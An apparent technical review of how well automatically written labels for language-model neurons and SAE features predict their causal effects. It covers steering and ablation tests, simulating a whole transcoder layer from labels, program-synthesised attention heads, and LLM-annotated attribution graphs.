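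These averages limit how many labels can do well on both firing and faithfulness. No score can exceed 1, so an average responsiveness of 0.74 means that at least 48% of the neurons score 0.5 or more. No score can be negative, so an average faithfulness of about 0.01 means that at most about a tenth of the neurons score 0.1 or more. At least 37% of the neurons must therefore have labels with a responsiveness of 0.5 or more and a faithfulness below 0.1, and the true share is probably higher.

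Improving the usual kind of label doesn't make it better at predicting what a feature does to the output. Adding 20 worked examples to a labelling prompt that had none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, but faithfulness stayed about the same (0.17 and 0.16). Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o as the labelling model raised clarity from 0.50 to 0.61 and left faithfulness at 0.17.

An accurate label can get a low faithfulness score because of how the score is measured. Puri and colleagues change a neuron by multiplying its activation, so a neuron that is close to zero on a random text stays close to zero. For SAE features, they start from the feature's highest recorded activation instead. This difference could explain much of the gap in scores between neurons and SAE features. The measure also gives zero to a feature that suppresses a concept, even if the label correctly names the concept. It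 doesn't check whether the model's text still makes sense.

### When the intervention is at fault

The main objection to these tests is that strong steering pushes the model outside its normal range, so the output may show how the model breaks down rather than what the feature normally does. Arad and colleagues boosted a feature that promotes "hair" while the model continued the prompt "She saw a". A weak boost had no effect, and a moderate one produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. With a stronger boost, the model just repeated the word "hair".

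Another feature that Arad and colleagues studied fires on the word "primary". When it was steered at high strength, the model repeated "school". They count this as failed steering, and a judge looking for the word "primary" would probably agree. But the input label helps explain the result, because "school" often follows "primary". A label can therefore fail a test that looks for the labelled concept in the output, even if it would have helped a thoughtful reader predict the effect.

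Steering a feature can also damage abilities unrelated to its label. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that steering features in two Llama models lowered their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A comparison with prompts that asked for the same behaviour suggests the steering itself caused most of the loss.

Researchers try to control for this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the output was incoherent. Gur-Arieh et al. and Paulo et al. adjusted the boost so that every feature changed the model's next-token predictions by the same average amount. This makes comparisons between features fairer, but the internal activations could still be abnormal.

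Another control is to steer with other directions of the same size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes steering vectors that were much larger than the model's natural changes in activation. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four comparison vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. Size alone therefore didn't produce the effect in that model, although the vectors were less specific in a second model.

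An intervention can also show no effect even when the feature has been identified correctly. In a small test model described in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a learned direction matched the true feature but had the opposite sign. Switching it "on" pushed the output into a range that the network cuts off at zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero.

Successful steering can also support a misleading label. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering directions from questions about social norms with answers marked A, B and C. When they reassigned the letters, the steering effect followed the old letters more than the judgements those letters had stood for. Testing only in the original format would have seemed to confirm a label that named the judgement.

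The objection is a good reason to distrust a single failure at high strength, but it can't explain all the failures, because Huang and colleagues used values the model had produced on real prompts, and Guo and colleagues removed features without boosting anything.

### Removing features that are already active

Removing an active feature tests its label under more natural conditions because it doesn't require unusually large values. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) uses this method on GPT-2 small and proposes five stages for establishing what a feature does: state the hypotheses in advance, find candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and evaluate the features in a practical application.

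The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". For each of 16 names, Munigety found an SAE feature that fired strongly when that name was the recipient and weakly when it was the giver. Descriptions such as "Mary is the recipient" came from these measurements rather than from a labelling model, but they work like labels. This one implies that removing the feature should make "Mary" less likely.

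The effect was in the predicted direction. On prompts where the feature's name was the answer, removing the feature reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by about 0.7 on average, from roughly 3.7. Removing it had almost no effect on other prompts. When Munigety removed 15 such features at once, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways of finding the answer. That may be true, but most of the 15 features concern names that don't appear in a given prompt, so removing them all is a weaker test of redundancy than it seems.

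A feature's selectivity did not predict the size of its effect. The "Sid" feature fired 322 times as strongly when Sid was the recipient as when he was the giver, and removing it caused a drop of 0.34. The "Jane" feature had a ratio of 19, and removing it caused a drop of 1.16. Across ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. This is weak evidence of a negative relationship, because a correlation this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time with ten features, and the ratios depend on very small activations in the denominator.

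Rewording the prompts as "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a drink to" more than halved the average effect of removing the features. The features still fired strongly, and they still perfectly distinguished prompts where their name was the recipient from prompts without that name. The effect of removing the feature fell from 0.85 to 0.08 for "Sid", but only from 0.92 to 0.74 for "Mary". A label can therefore predict firing equally well in two kinds of sentence even when the feature affects the output in one and hardly affects it in the other. This is a single task in a small model, so it doesn't show how common such changes are.

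*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* provides broader evidence that a feature's effects vary with context, covering three SAE designs for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few features changed the scores in the same direction each time. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more regular effects, but these effects still usually varied along several directions.

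The effects were most scattered for features that support an operation such as copying. In one task, the model reads a random sequence of words and, when the sequence repeats, has to produce the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps with this might promote "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in another. TokenChange would probably miss such a feature because it averages over random prompts.

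A description such as "copies the word that followed last time" could still be right in every case, and a reader with the prompt could use it to predict the output. Only four or five such features per SAE turned up in the copying task, but they suggest that some labels fail because they name a concept instead of describing an operation.

### Whether better labels mean better steering

If labels captured what features do to the output, features with good labels should also be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), using 90 SAEs trained on three models. They scored each SAE's labels by how well a judge could use them to predict when its features fire, and its steering by whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

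The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, which means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with better labels also steers better, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative among those with the most active features.

Many features hardly affect the output, and including them could hide a stronger relationship between label scores and steering among the rest. Wang and colleagues therefore selected features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token when boosted. This improved steering, but its relationship with label scores disappeared. The study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the better-labelled features within one SAE steer better.

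Choosing features by their measured effects is more reliable than choosing them by their labels. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the steering score for Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Their reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to an earlier benchmark's SAE results, which were lower than their own unfiltered results.

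*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) finds a similar gap when AI agents search for features. When the agents looked for a feature that represents Portuguese, many of their candidates separated Portuguese from other texts well by activation, but only a few reliably made the model answer in Portuguese.

Guo and colleagues also found that features selected by gradients had larger average effects on new prompts than features selected by correlation with the output. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, so a labelling pipeline could add estimated effects to its labels with little extra compute.

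## Running a model on activations predicted from labels

Tests of single features don't show how much errors in the labels matter when the network uses many features at once. A more direct test is to run the network on activations predicted from the labels. If the labels contain enough information, the network should predict the next token about as well as it does with its original activations.

Success would be a step towards rewriting a whole neural network in a form people can read. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) connects this aim to two earlier proposals. In "microscope AI", people would study what a network has learned and use that knowledge themselves instead of deploying the network. In "imitative generalization", they would optimise a network together with human-readable notes about it, looking for the combination that is most plausible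 in advance. Both proposals depend on descriptions that preserve what the network knows.

### Simulating one neuron

In its 2023 test of single neurons, OpenAI compared how much the output changed when the simulator's predictions replaced a neuron's activations with how much it changed when the neuron was fixed at its average activation. Atkinson and Feucht give the resulting score as

1 − (average change with simulated activations) ÷ (average change with the mean activation).

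The "change" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. If fixing the neuron at its mean changes the output by 0.010 and using the simulated activations changes it by 0.008, the score is 1 − 0.008/0.010 = 0.2. A perfect simulation scores 1, and a label that helps no more than knowing the neuron's mean scores 0.

The test took a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly relied on simulation scores, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. A result for one neuron doesn't show how errors in many neurons combine. The other neurons still have their correct values, which can keep the output nearly right even if the simulated neuron is badly wrong.

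### Simulating a whole layer

Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, simulated all the features of a layer at once. They trained a transcoder to imitate the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. The transcoder has 32,768 features and keeps only the 32 most active on each token. It also has a linear shortcut from input to output, which made the imitation more accurate without lowering the features' interpretability scores. Paulo and colleagues' automated pipeline then wrote a one-sentence label for each feature.

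Paulo and Belrose used Llama 3 8B as the simulator. They gave it a piece of text and one label, and asked it to rate how strongly the last token fitted the label. The paper describes a scale from 0 to 10, but the prompt printed in it uses 0 to 9. They also told Llama that most tokens would have no relation to the label. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. For example, probabilities of 70% for a rating of 0, 20% for 1 and 10% for 5 would give an average of 0.7.

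They did this for every label on 10,000 prompts, which took nearly 328 million ratings. After rescaling the ratings, they kept the 32 highest for each prompt and used them as the transcoder's activations. They left the decoder vectors and the rest of Pythia unchanged. The labels were therefore needed only to predict when each feature fires and how strongly, but for all the features at once.

### Quantile normalization

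The ratings needed rescaling because Llama predicted high activations several orders of magnitude too often. When Paulo and Belrose used the raw ratings, Pythia did about as badly as a model that had barely begun training.

Their solution, quantile normalization, keeps the order of a feature's ratings but replaces their values. A rating *r* becomes

*Q*(*F*(*r*)),

where *F*(*r*) is the share of the feature's ratings that are no higher than *r*, and *Q* gives the true activation at the same position in the feature's distribution. A rating at the 99.95th percentile becomes the activation at the 99.95th percentile. An average feature fires on 32 of every 32,768 tokens, or about 0.1%, so any rating outside its top 0.1% becomes zero.

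The true distribution came from running the transcoder on 10 million tokens, while the distribution of ratings came from the 10,000 prompts. So the experiment did not rely on labels alone, because measured activations determined how often each feature could fire and how strongly.

### No better than switching the layer off

When the researchers simulated every feature, Pythia predicted the next token about as well as when they set the layer's output to zero. A simulator that always predicted that no feature fires, regardless of the labels, would have done about as well.

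Paulo and Belrose put the losses in perspective by comparing them with checkpoints, copies of Pythia saved at earlier stages of its training.

| What replaces the original layer | Checkpoint with a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its true activations | About 25% of the training data |
| Transcoder with activations predicted from labels | 10–15% |
| Zero output | About the same as predicted activations |
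| Transcoder with raw ratings | Barely trained |

The first row shows that much of the damage comes from the transcoder, not the labels. The percentages are approximate because the loss on these prompts didn't fall steadily during training. They also overstate the damage, since language models improve fastest early in training.

The researchers also tried simulating only some of the features and leaving the rest at their true activations. When they chose the features whose labels had the best detection scores, the loss rose about as much as when they set the same share of the transcoder to zero, whatever that share was. When they chose features at random, the loss was higher than with zeroing. Detection scores therefore identified features that were safer to simulate, but even for those features, using the labels was little better than predicting zero activation. Without normalization, simulating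 just 20% of the features spoiled the model's performance.

Repeating the experiment on 1,000 prompts with an SAE on the same layer's residual stream gave similar results. The SAE was a worse starting point, because inserting it with its true activations already raised the model's loss to nearly that of a checkpoint trained on 10% of the data.

These comparisons use the median change across prompts because a few prompts had very large changes. They therefore reflect a typical prompt and give little information about the worst failures.

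### Why 99% accuracy is too low

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to low specificity. Specificity is the share of inactive features that the simulator correctly predicts to be inactive. On any token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are not. At 99% specificity, the simulator would wrongly activate about 327 features, ten times the number that should be active. They observed a specificity of around 80%, which means about 6,500 wrongly activated features.

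| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of predicted firings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

*The last column assumes that the simulator also finds all 32 active features.*

Detection tests don't reveal this problem because the feature fires in about half of their passages, whereas inside the model silent features outnumber active ones by about a thousand to one. A label that leads to the right answer on 80% of the passages where the feature fires and 80% of those where it doesn't would score 0.80 on such a test, which is better than the typical Gemma label.

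Some tests of labels also contain clues that are absent when a model runs. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 small features. In most passages where a feature fired, its strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and found no sign that the scoring models used this clue. Still, the result shows that a test can be easy for reasons unrelated to the label. In the experiment by Paulo and Belrose, the token to be rated is always the last one, so its position provides no such clue.

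Normalization removes most false alarms but also some correct predictions. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of the 10,000 prompts. The simulator gives a rating above zero to 8 of those 10 and, at 80% specificity, to 1,998 of the others. Normalization keeps only the ten highest ratings. If three of them belong to prompts where the feature fires, correct predictions fall from 8 to 3 and false alarms fall from 1,998 to 7.

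| | Correct firings | Missed firings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalization | 8 | 2 | 1,998 |
| After normalization | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The false alarms nearly disappear, but the simulator now misses most of the real firings. To avoid both errors, it would have to rank the ten right prompts above nearly 10,000 others, and the label often lacks the detail for that.

### Why silence is hard to beat

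One might expect a few correct predictions to be better than none, but false alarms can outweigh them. Suppose the 32 active features all fire at strength 1, and all the decoder vectors involved have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. An output of zero misses 32 contributions, so its squared error is 32. A simulator that activates 32 features and gets *h* of them right misses 32 − *h* contributions and adds 32 − *h* wrong ones, for an error of

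2 × (32 − *h*) = 64 − 2*h*.

It does better than silence only if more than half of its choices are right. With ten right, the error is 44.

The same choices would do less harm at lower strength. If the simulator activates its 32 features at strength *s* instead of 1, the error is 32 − 2*sh* + 32*s*², which is lowest at *s* = *h*/32. With ten right, the best strength is about 0.31 and the error is about 29, slightly below the 32 from activating no features. Quantile normalization instead gives the predictions the full range of true activations, however unreliable they are. Part of the failure may therefore come from how the researchers converted ratings into activations. In this example, though, the possible improvement is small, and squared error is only a rough guide to how well the model predicts the next token.

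### Better results with true activation statistics

Simulated features did beat zeroing in one version of the experiment, where Paulo and Belrose took each feature's true distribution from the test prompts instead of the 10 million tokens. This lowered the loss significantly.

Paulo and Belrose think the original version did poorly because it used too few ratings. An average feature fires on only about ten of the 10,000 prompts, so the cutoff between firing and not firing depends on roughly its ten highest ratings. With 1,000 prompts it would depend on about one, and the results were indeed much worse. They expect that 100,000 prompts would be enough to beat zeroing without using the test prompts' true activations, but that would take about 3.3 billion ratings, which they could not afford.

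The improvement is encouraging, but some of it probably comes from information that no label contains. If a feature never fires on the test prompts, its true distribution is all zeros, and normalization removes all its false positives. But the statistics don't indicate which prompts make a feature fire, so the labels probably contributed too.

The best fixed output would also be at least as strict a baseline as zero, since zero is one of the options, and it might be stricter. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, point out that two replacements can both remove all information about the input and still damage the model to different degrees, so the extra damage from the worse one can't be due to the missing information alone. OpenAI's test of single neurons used the average activation as its baseline. Paulo and Belrose report no comparison with an average output,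 so their improved version could do better than zero and still do worse than another fixed output.

How much this choice matters depends on the experiment. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares three replacements for parts of a transformer: zeros, average outputs, and outputs from a different input. When the researchers replaced only the parts they had identified as necessary for a prediction, the three results were within seven percentage points of each other. When they kept those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction was preserved in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages, and 3% with outputs from a different input.

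### Whether a stronger simulator would help

Paulo and Belrose blame the labels for being too vague, but they used only one simulator, Llama, so their experiment can't separate the quality of the labels from Llama's ability to use them. Chen's results suggest that a better simulator would improve the predictions. On ordinary web text, predictions by Llama 3.1 8B had an average correlation of 0.194 with the true activations of 49 GPT-2 small features. With the labels shuffled among features, the correlation fell to 0.019, so Llama was using the labels. Jev, a commercial model built to choose among fixed answers, reached 0.331 with the same labels and texts.

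Llama therefore did not use all the information in the labels. But 0.331 is a low correlation, and the feature fired on about half of the texts. False positives would be a much bigger problem in ordinary text, where an average feature is inactive on 99.9% of tokens.

Even a strong simulator can't distinguish two features with the same label, so Paulo and Belrose suggest writing labels from pairs of very similar features to capture their differences. Showing the simulator many labels at once might also help, because it currently rates each feature without comparing its label with others that would fit the text better.

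The experiment's small scale probably made the task easier in some ways. Paulo and Belrose replaced only one layer, and they expected that replacing every feedforward layer would make the model completely unusable. A larger dictionary would also need labels with higher specificity. With a million features, of which 100 are active, a specificity of 99% would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and even 99.99% would produce about 100, as many as there are active features. However, features in a larger model might be easier to describe, and labels longer than one sentence could include more of the conditions under which a feature is inactive.

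As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with a stronger simulator or with contrastive labels. Researchers have used stronger simulators and checked specificity, but only to score labels. Van der Ben and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash for their simulation scores. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a newer labelling method, measures specificity as the difference between a feature's average activation on high-activating samples and its average on low-activating ones. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao instead trains one model to write text from which another can rebuild a small model's internal changes.

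### Contrastive labels in image models

The closest work with contrastive labels is on image classifiers. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a classifier's activations. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1 ten images that activated the feature and ten that didn't. Half of the non-activating images closely resembled the activating ones. GPT-4.1 named the concept and marked whether it was present in up to 1,000 images.

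De Santis and colleagues used these annotations to train a new layer that detects the named concepts, followed by a simple classifier that uses only the layer's outputs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 categories, this model was right 72.2% of the time when about five concepts accounted for nearly all of each decision, compared with 76.2% for the original classifier.

That is a small loss, but the new layer takes the original network's activations as input, not activations predicted from text. The original activations can carry information that the concept names don't mention. On a dataset of bird species, random words in place of concept names gave similar accuracy once each decision could use ten or more concepts, though the real names did better with three to five. De Santis and colleagues also left the SAE features out of the final model, because they regard a feature's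 name as a hypothesis about what the feature does.

### Programs instead of sentences

Text has worked better as a replacement when it was code. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of an attention head's patterns and had it write a Python program that computes the pattern from the input text. They scored how well the program matched the head by summing the smaller of the true and predicted weights for every pair of tokens, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program gives them 1 and 0, the score is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.67.

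For each head, Hayes and colleagues chose the best match from all the programs written for that model. In GPT-2 small, this was usually a program written for a different head. They then replaced heads with their matched programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by as little as 16%. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, the programs did better than setting the heads' output to zero at every replacement level tested. When they deliberately used programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads, so the programs' content clearly mattered.

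Unlike a label, a program gives exact numbers without another model having to interpret it. Its task is also easier, because it only has to divide attention among the tokens in the text, while the label simulator had to find 32 active features among 32,768.

Hayes and colleagues also started with heads that were relatively easy to replace. Many heads attend mainly to the first token, which is simple to express in code, and some contribute little to the output. In TinyLlama-1.1B, programs were no better than zeros until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads. They measured perplexity on simple children's stories from the same collection they had used to write the programs. The programs also described only where each head attends, while the original weights still determined what information it moved.

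## Circuit diagrams built from labels

Running a model from text requires a value for every feature at once. A circuit diagram requires less, because it only has to show which parts of the model led to an answer on one prompt. The features and arrows in an attribution graph don't depend on labels, but labels matter when someone merges the features into supernodes. This step determines much of what a reader sees. If two connected features go into the same group, the arrow between them disappears from the diagram, and a feature that fits no group is left out.

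Annotating one graph by hand can take one or two hours. When Lindsey and colleagues listed automating this work as an open question in 2025, people had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Three pipelines now automate it using different evidence. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* sorts features by their descriptions alone. *ADAG* sorts neurons by measured influence and writes the labels afterwards. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) sorts features by how they respond to a few test prompts.

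| Pipeline | What determines the groups | Where the names come from |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* | Feature descriptions, sorted by a language model that also sees the prompt | The same language model |
| *ADAG* | How much each input token drives a neuron, and how much the neuron drives each possible output | A language model, after the grouping |
| Birardi and Paulo | Fixed rules about where a feature fires in the test prompts | Words in the test prompts |

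### Sorting features by their descriptions

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B. For each feature in a pruned graph, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini writes a description from five texts on which the feature fires and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. Working from these descriptions, GPT-5 mini then proposes named groups for the 50 most influential features. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group. Finally, it merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves features that seem misplaced. It never receives a feature's layer or position in the prompt, or any of the graph's arrows. The process costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of nearly 600.

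The researchers tested the pipeline on 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", half about US states and half about countries. In 97 cases, one of the groups was named after the intermediate state or country. In two others, the graph contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had not grouped, and in the last it contained none. Switching off the intermediate group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activations made it more likely, whether or not Gemma had originally completed the prompt correctly.

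### What the detection scores measure

The researchers also compared their groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. For each group, they had a model describe every member feature and then condense the descriptions into one. In Feature Detection, a judge model reads the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In Text Detection, it reads ten texts and must pick the five that activate a feature in the group.

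| Source of the groups | Features per group | Feature Detection | Text Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, 200 most influential features | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

*Average scores from LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs.*

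Feature Detection only compares descriptions with other descriptions, so the gap between 93.4% and 66.6% is not clear evidence that the pipeline beats human annotators. A pipeline that groups features by how similar their descriptions are will naturally do well on it. Two "Texas" features would pass easily even if one promoted "Austin" and the other suppressed it, like the cancelling features in the earlier toy case. Human annotators can also lose points for good decisions, such as putting the Llama neuron described in terms of the word "is" in the "say a capital" group. Its effect places it there, but a judge with only the descriptions might well reject it.

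The choice of wrong options, which come from ungrouped features in the same graph, probably widens the gap further. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so many of the several hundred others may also have fitted one of their groups. When GPT-5 mini sorts every feature, most of the suitable ones end up in groups, and the rest are easier to rule out. This would explain why the score hardly changes between the top 50 and the top 200 features, then rises by more than 11 points when GPT-5 mini sorts them all.

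Text Detection is tied more closely to the model's behavior because it depends on which texts activate the features. The advantage almost disappears on this measure, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups score slightly higher, at 72.0% against 70.9%.

### Whether the annotator supplies the story

In all three phases, GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens, even when it describes a single feature. It could therefore guess the Texas step and name a group after it without any evidence from the graph. The instructions also favour such a group, because they protect intermediate reasoning steps from removal and call for specific place names where the descriptions support them. One of their examples of a good name is "say California".

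The instructions say that names must come from the descriptions and not from the prompt, but the model can see the prompt and may still use it. The random grouping in the table tests whether groups are coherent, not where their names come from. Two controls would test this more directly, but the paper reports neither. One would give GPT-5 mini the Dallas prompt with features from an unrelated graph and count how often it still produced a "Texas" group. The other would hide the prompt.

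Two results make it unlikely that GPT-5 mini simply invents the step. It produced no intermediate group for the one graph that had no suitable features. The researchers also ran the same pipeline on graphs made of neurons instead of transcoder features. In the example about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder version had a "Vermont" group and the neuron version did not, although GPT-5 mini had the same prompt both times. These results don't exclude a subtler bias, in which GPT-5 mini searches a long list of descriptions for the expected step and gives that step more prominence than it has in the model being studied.

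The interventions are good evidence that the intermediate groups affect the answer, but they lack a control. The pruned graph contains only features with a large influence on the output, so switching off another group of the same size might also make the correct answer less likely, whatever its label. The researchers don't report this comparison.

The researchers treat the pipeline only as a source of hypotheses. In one demonstration, they annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was, and read the top ten themselves. They found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork of the Flathead River". Several groups in the graph for "Fork" were about rivers, so the researchers suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. A simpler possibility is that river features make "Fork"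 likely, and the diagram doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Grammar and arithmetic

The instructions tell GPT-5 mini to discard grammatical features. Those for the first phase forbid groups for grammatical or structural patterns "under any circumstances", though other parts allow exceptions when the prompt is about grammar. Discarding these features makes diagrams easier to read when the question is about geography, but some prompts require the model to work out grammar. Three of the 15 prompts in the comparison with people test whether Gemma chooses "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys on the cabinet", and a fourth depends on how the model parses a sentence. The paper doesn't score these four separately or include any of them in its eight side-by-side examples.

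Lindsey and colleagues describe a case where discarding such features would remove the explanation. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" could continue with "he was arrested" if "the file" is the object of "changed", or with "was discarded" if "the file" is the subject of what follows. A small Llama model has features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and changing their activations changes how the model continues.

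The pipeline showed a different weakness on arithmetic. Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the result. The researchers ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 groups.

| What the group's name refers to | Groups | Share |
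|---|---|---|
| A token in the input | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

*Classification from LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs.*

For 114 + 405, the groups included "digit 1/4", "plus sign" and "digit tokens". For 60 + 90, they included "year digits", "digits and currency" and "plus as 'at least'". No group label in either diagram referred to carrying, the size of the sum or looking up a result.

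Yet these groups scored 87% on Feature Detection, well above the 66.6% that human groups scored on the other prompts. They scored 70% on Text Detection. The researchers conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. This is the clearest evidence against using such scores to validate a diagram, because a reader of the arithmetic graphs would find consistent groups but learn almost nothing about how the model adds.

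The descriptions are probably the cause. A feature that detects a certain pair of digits may fire on dates and prices in ordinary text, and five such examples won't suggest addition. Gemma's transcoder features may also divide the computation differently from Claude's, since the researchers did not check by other means which mechanisms were present. But either way, GPT-5 mini could not have recovered the mechanisms from these descriptions.

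### Grouping neurons by influence

*ADAG* avoids this dependence by grouping neurons before anyone describes them. It gives each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt, made of two lists of numbers. The first shows how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second shows how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token:

input attribution of token *i* = *xᵢ* · ∂*m*/∂*xᵢ*

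output contribution to token *j* = *m* · ∂*yⱼ*/∂*m*

Here *m* is the neuron's activation, *xᵢ* is the embedding of input token *i*, and *yⱼ* is the score of possible output *j*. The derivatives come from a simplified version of the model that treats its nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for that prompt. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the score of "Austin", the neuron contributes 1 to that score.

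Ordinary labels rely on the text around the token where a neuron fires and on the tokens the neuron promotes directly. The researchers call this a locality bias. To measure how much it misses in Llama 3.1 8B, they sampled 128 neurons per layer, found the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly, and traced the activations back to the input. The preceding eight tokens accounted for most of the attribution only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share came from further back.

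A neuron can also affect predictions at later positions in the text. For each next token in 100 web documents, the researchers found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct prediction. In the lowest layer, more than half of these neurons were at an earlier position in the text. A label based on what a neuron writes where it fires would miss such an effect. Both measurements exclude the special token that marks the beginning of the text, which receives most of the attribution in later layers, so they describe how influence is divided among the remaining tokens.

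To group the neurons, *ADAG* compares their profiles. For each prompt, it calculates how similar two neurons' input attributions are (*a*) and how similar their output contributions are (*c*), sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2*ac* ÷ (*a* + *c*).

Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same tokens (*a* = 0.9). If their effects are also alike (*c* = 0.8), the similarity is about 0.85. If their effects are opposed (*c* = −0.8), it is zero. For the opposed pair, an ordinary average would give 0.05, and adding 1 and halving, a common way to make such values positive, would raise that to 0.525. The pipeline averages the similarity over all prompts where both neurons appear, then runs a standard clustering algorithm. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

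### Promoting and suppressing

The researchers often saw neurons that responded to the same tokens but pushed the output in opposite directions, so they used the harmonic mean to keep such neurons in separate clusters. They measured how often different clustering methods grouped these neurons together on the state capitals task.

| Clustering method | Opposite pairs, 16 groups | Opposite pairs, 64 groups |
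|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised spectral clustering (*ADAG*) | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero, same clustering | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary mean, shifted to be positive, same clustering | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised spectral clustering | 1.3% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero, unnormalised | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary mean, shifted to be positive, unnormalised | 0.1% | 2.0% |
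| K-means on the combined profiles | 14.4% | 10.3% |
| Ward's method on the combined profiles | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on the combined profiles | 20.2% | 22.5% |

*Share of pairs within a group whose contributions to all outputs have opposite signs, from ADAG.*

The last three methods also use measured effects but still group many opposing neurons together. The method in the fourth row uses the same similarity measure as the first, but without normalisation its groups are very uneven in size, and the large ones bring opposing neurons together. The count includes only pairs with opposite effects on every output. It leaves out two neurons that affect "Dallas" and "Houston" in the same direction but "Austin" in opposite directions, though that difference could be the one that matters.

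Nobody has reported this figure for groups made from descriptions. It could be high, since a description gives little indication of whether an effect on a particular answer is positive or negative, and opposing contributions are common. *Through the Looking Glass* adds up what each feedforward unit and attention channel contributes to the score of the predicted token. Across 18 models, the contributions against that token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour.

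A related mistake is to merge features for "X" with features for "say X". On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" features lead towards "Austin", while "say Texas" features promote the wrong answer, "Texas". *ADAG* reports that switching off a group called "capital city first token" in Llama changed the top answer from "Austin" at 96.5% to "Texas" at 93.4%. A single "Texas" node would combine part of the route to the right answer with support for its main competitor. Merging "capital" with "say a capital" would instead hide the arrow from the question to the form of the answer inside one node.

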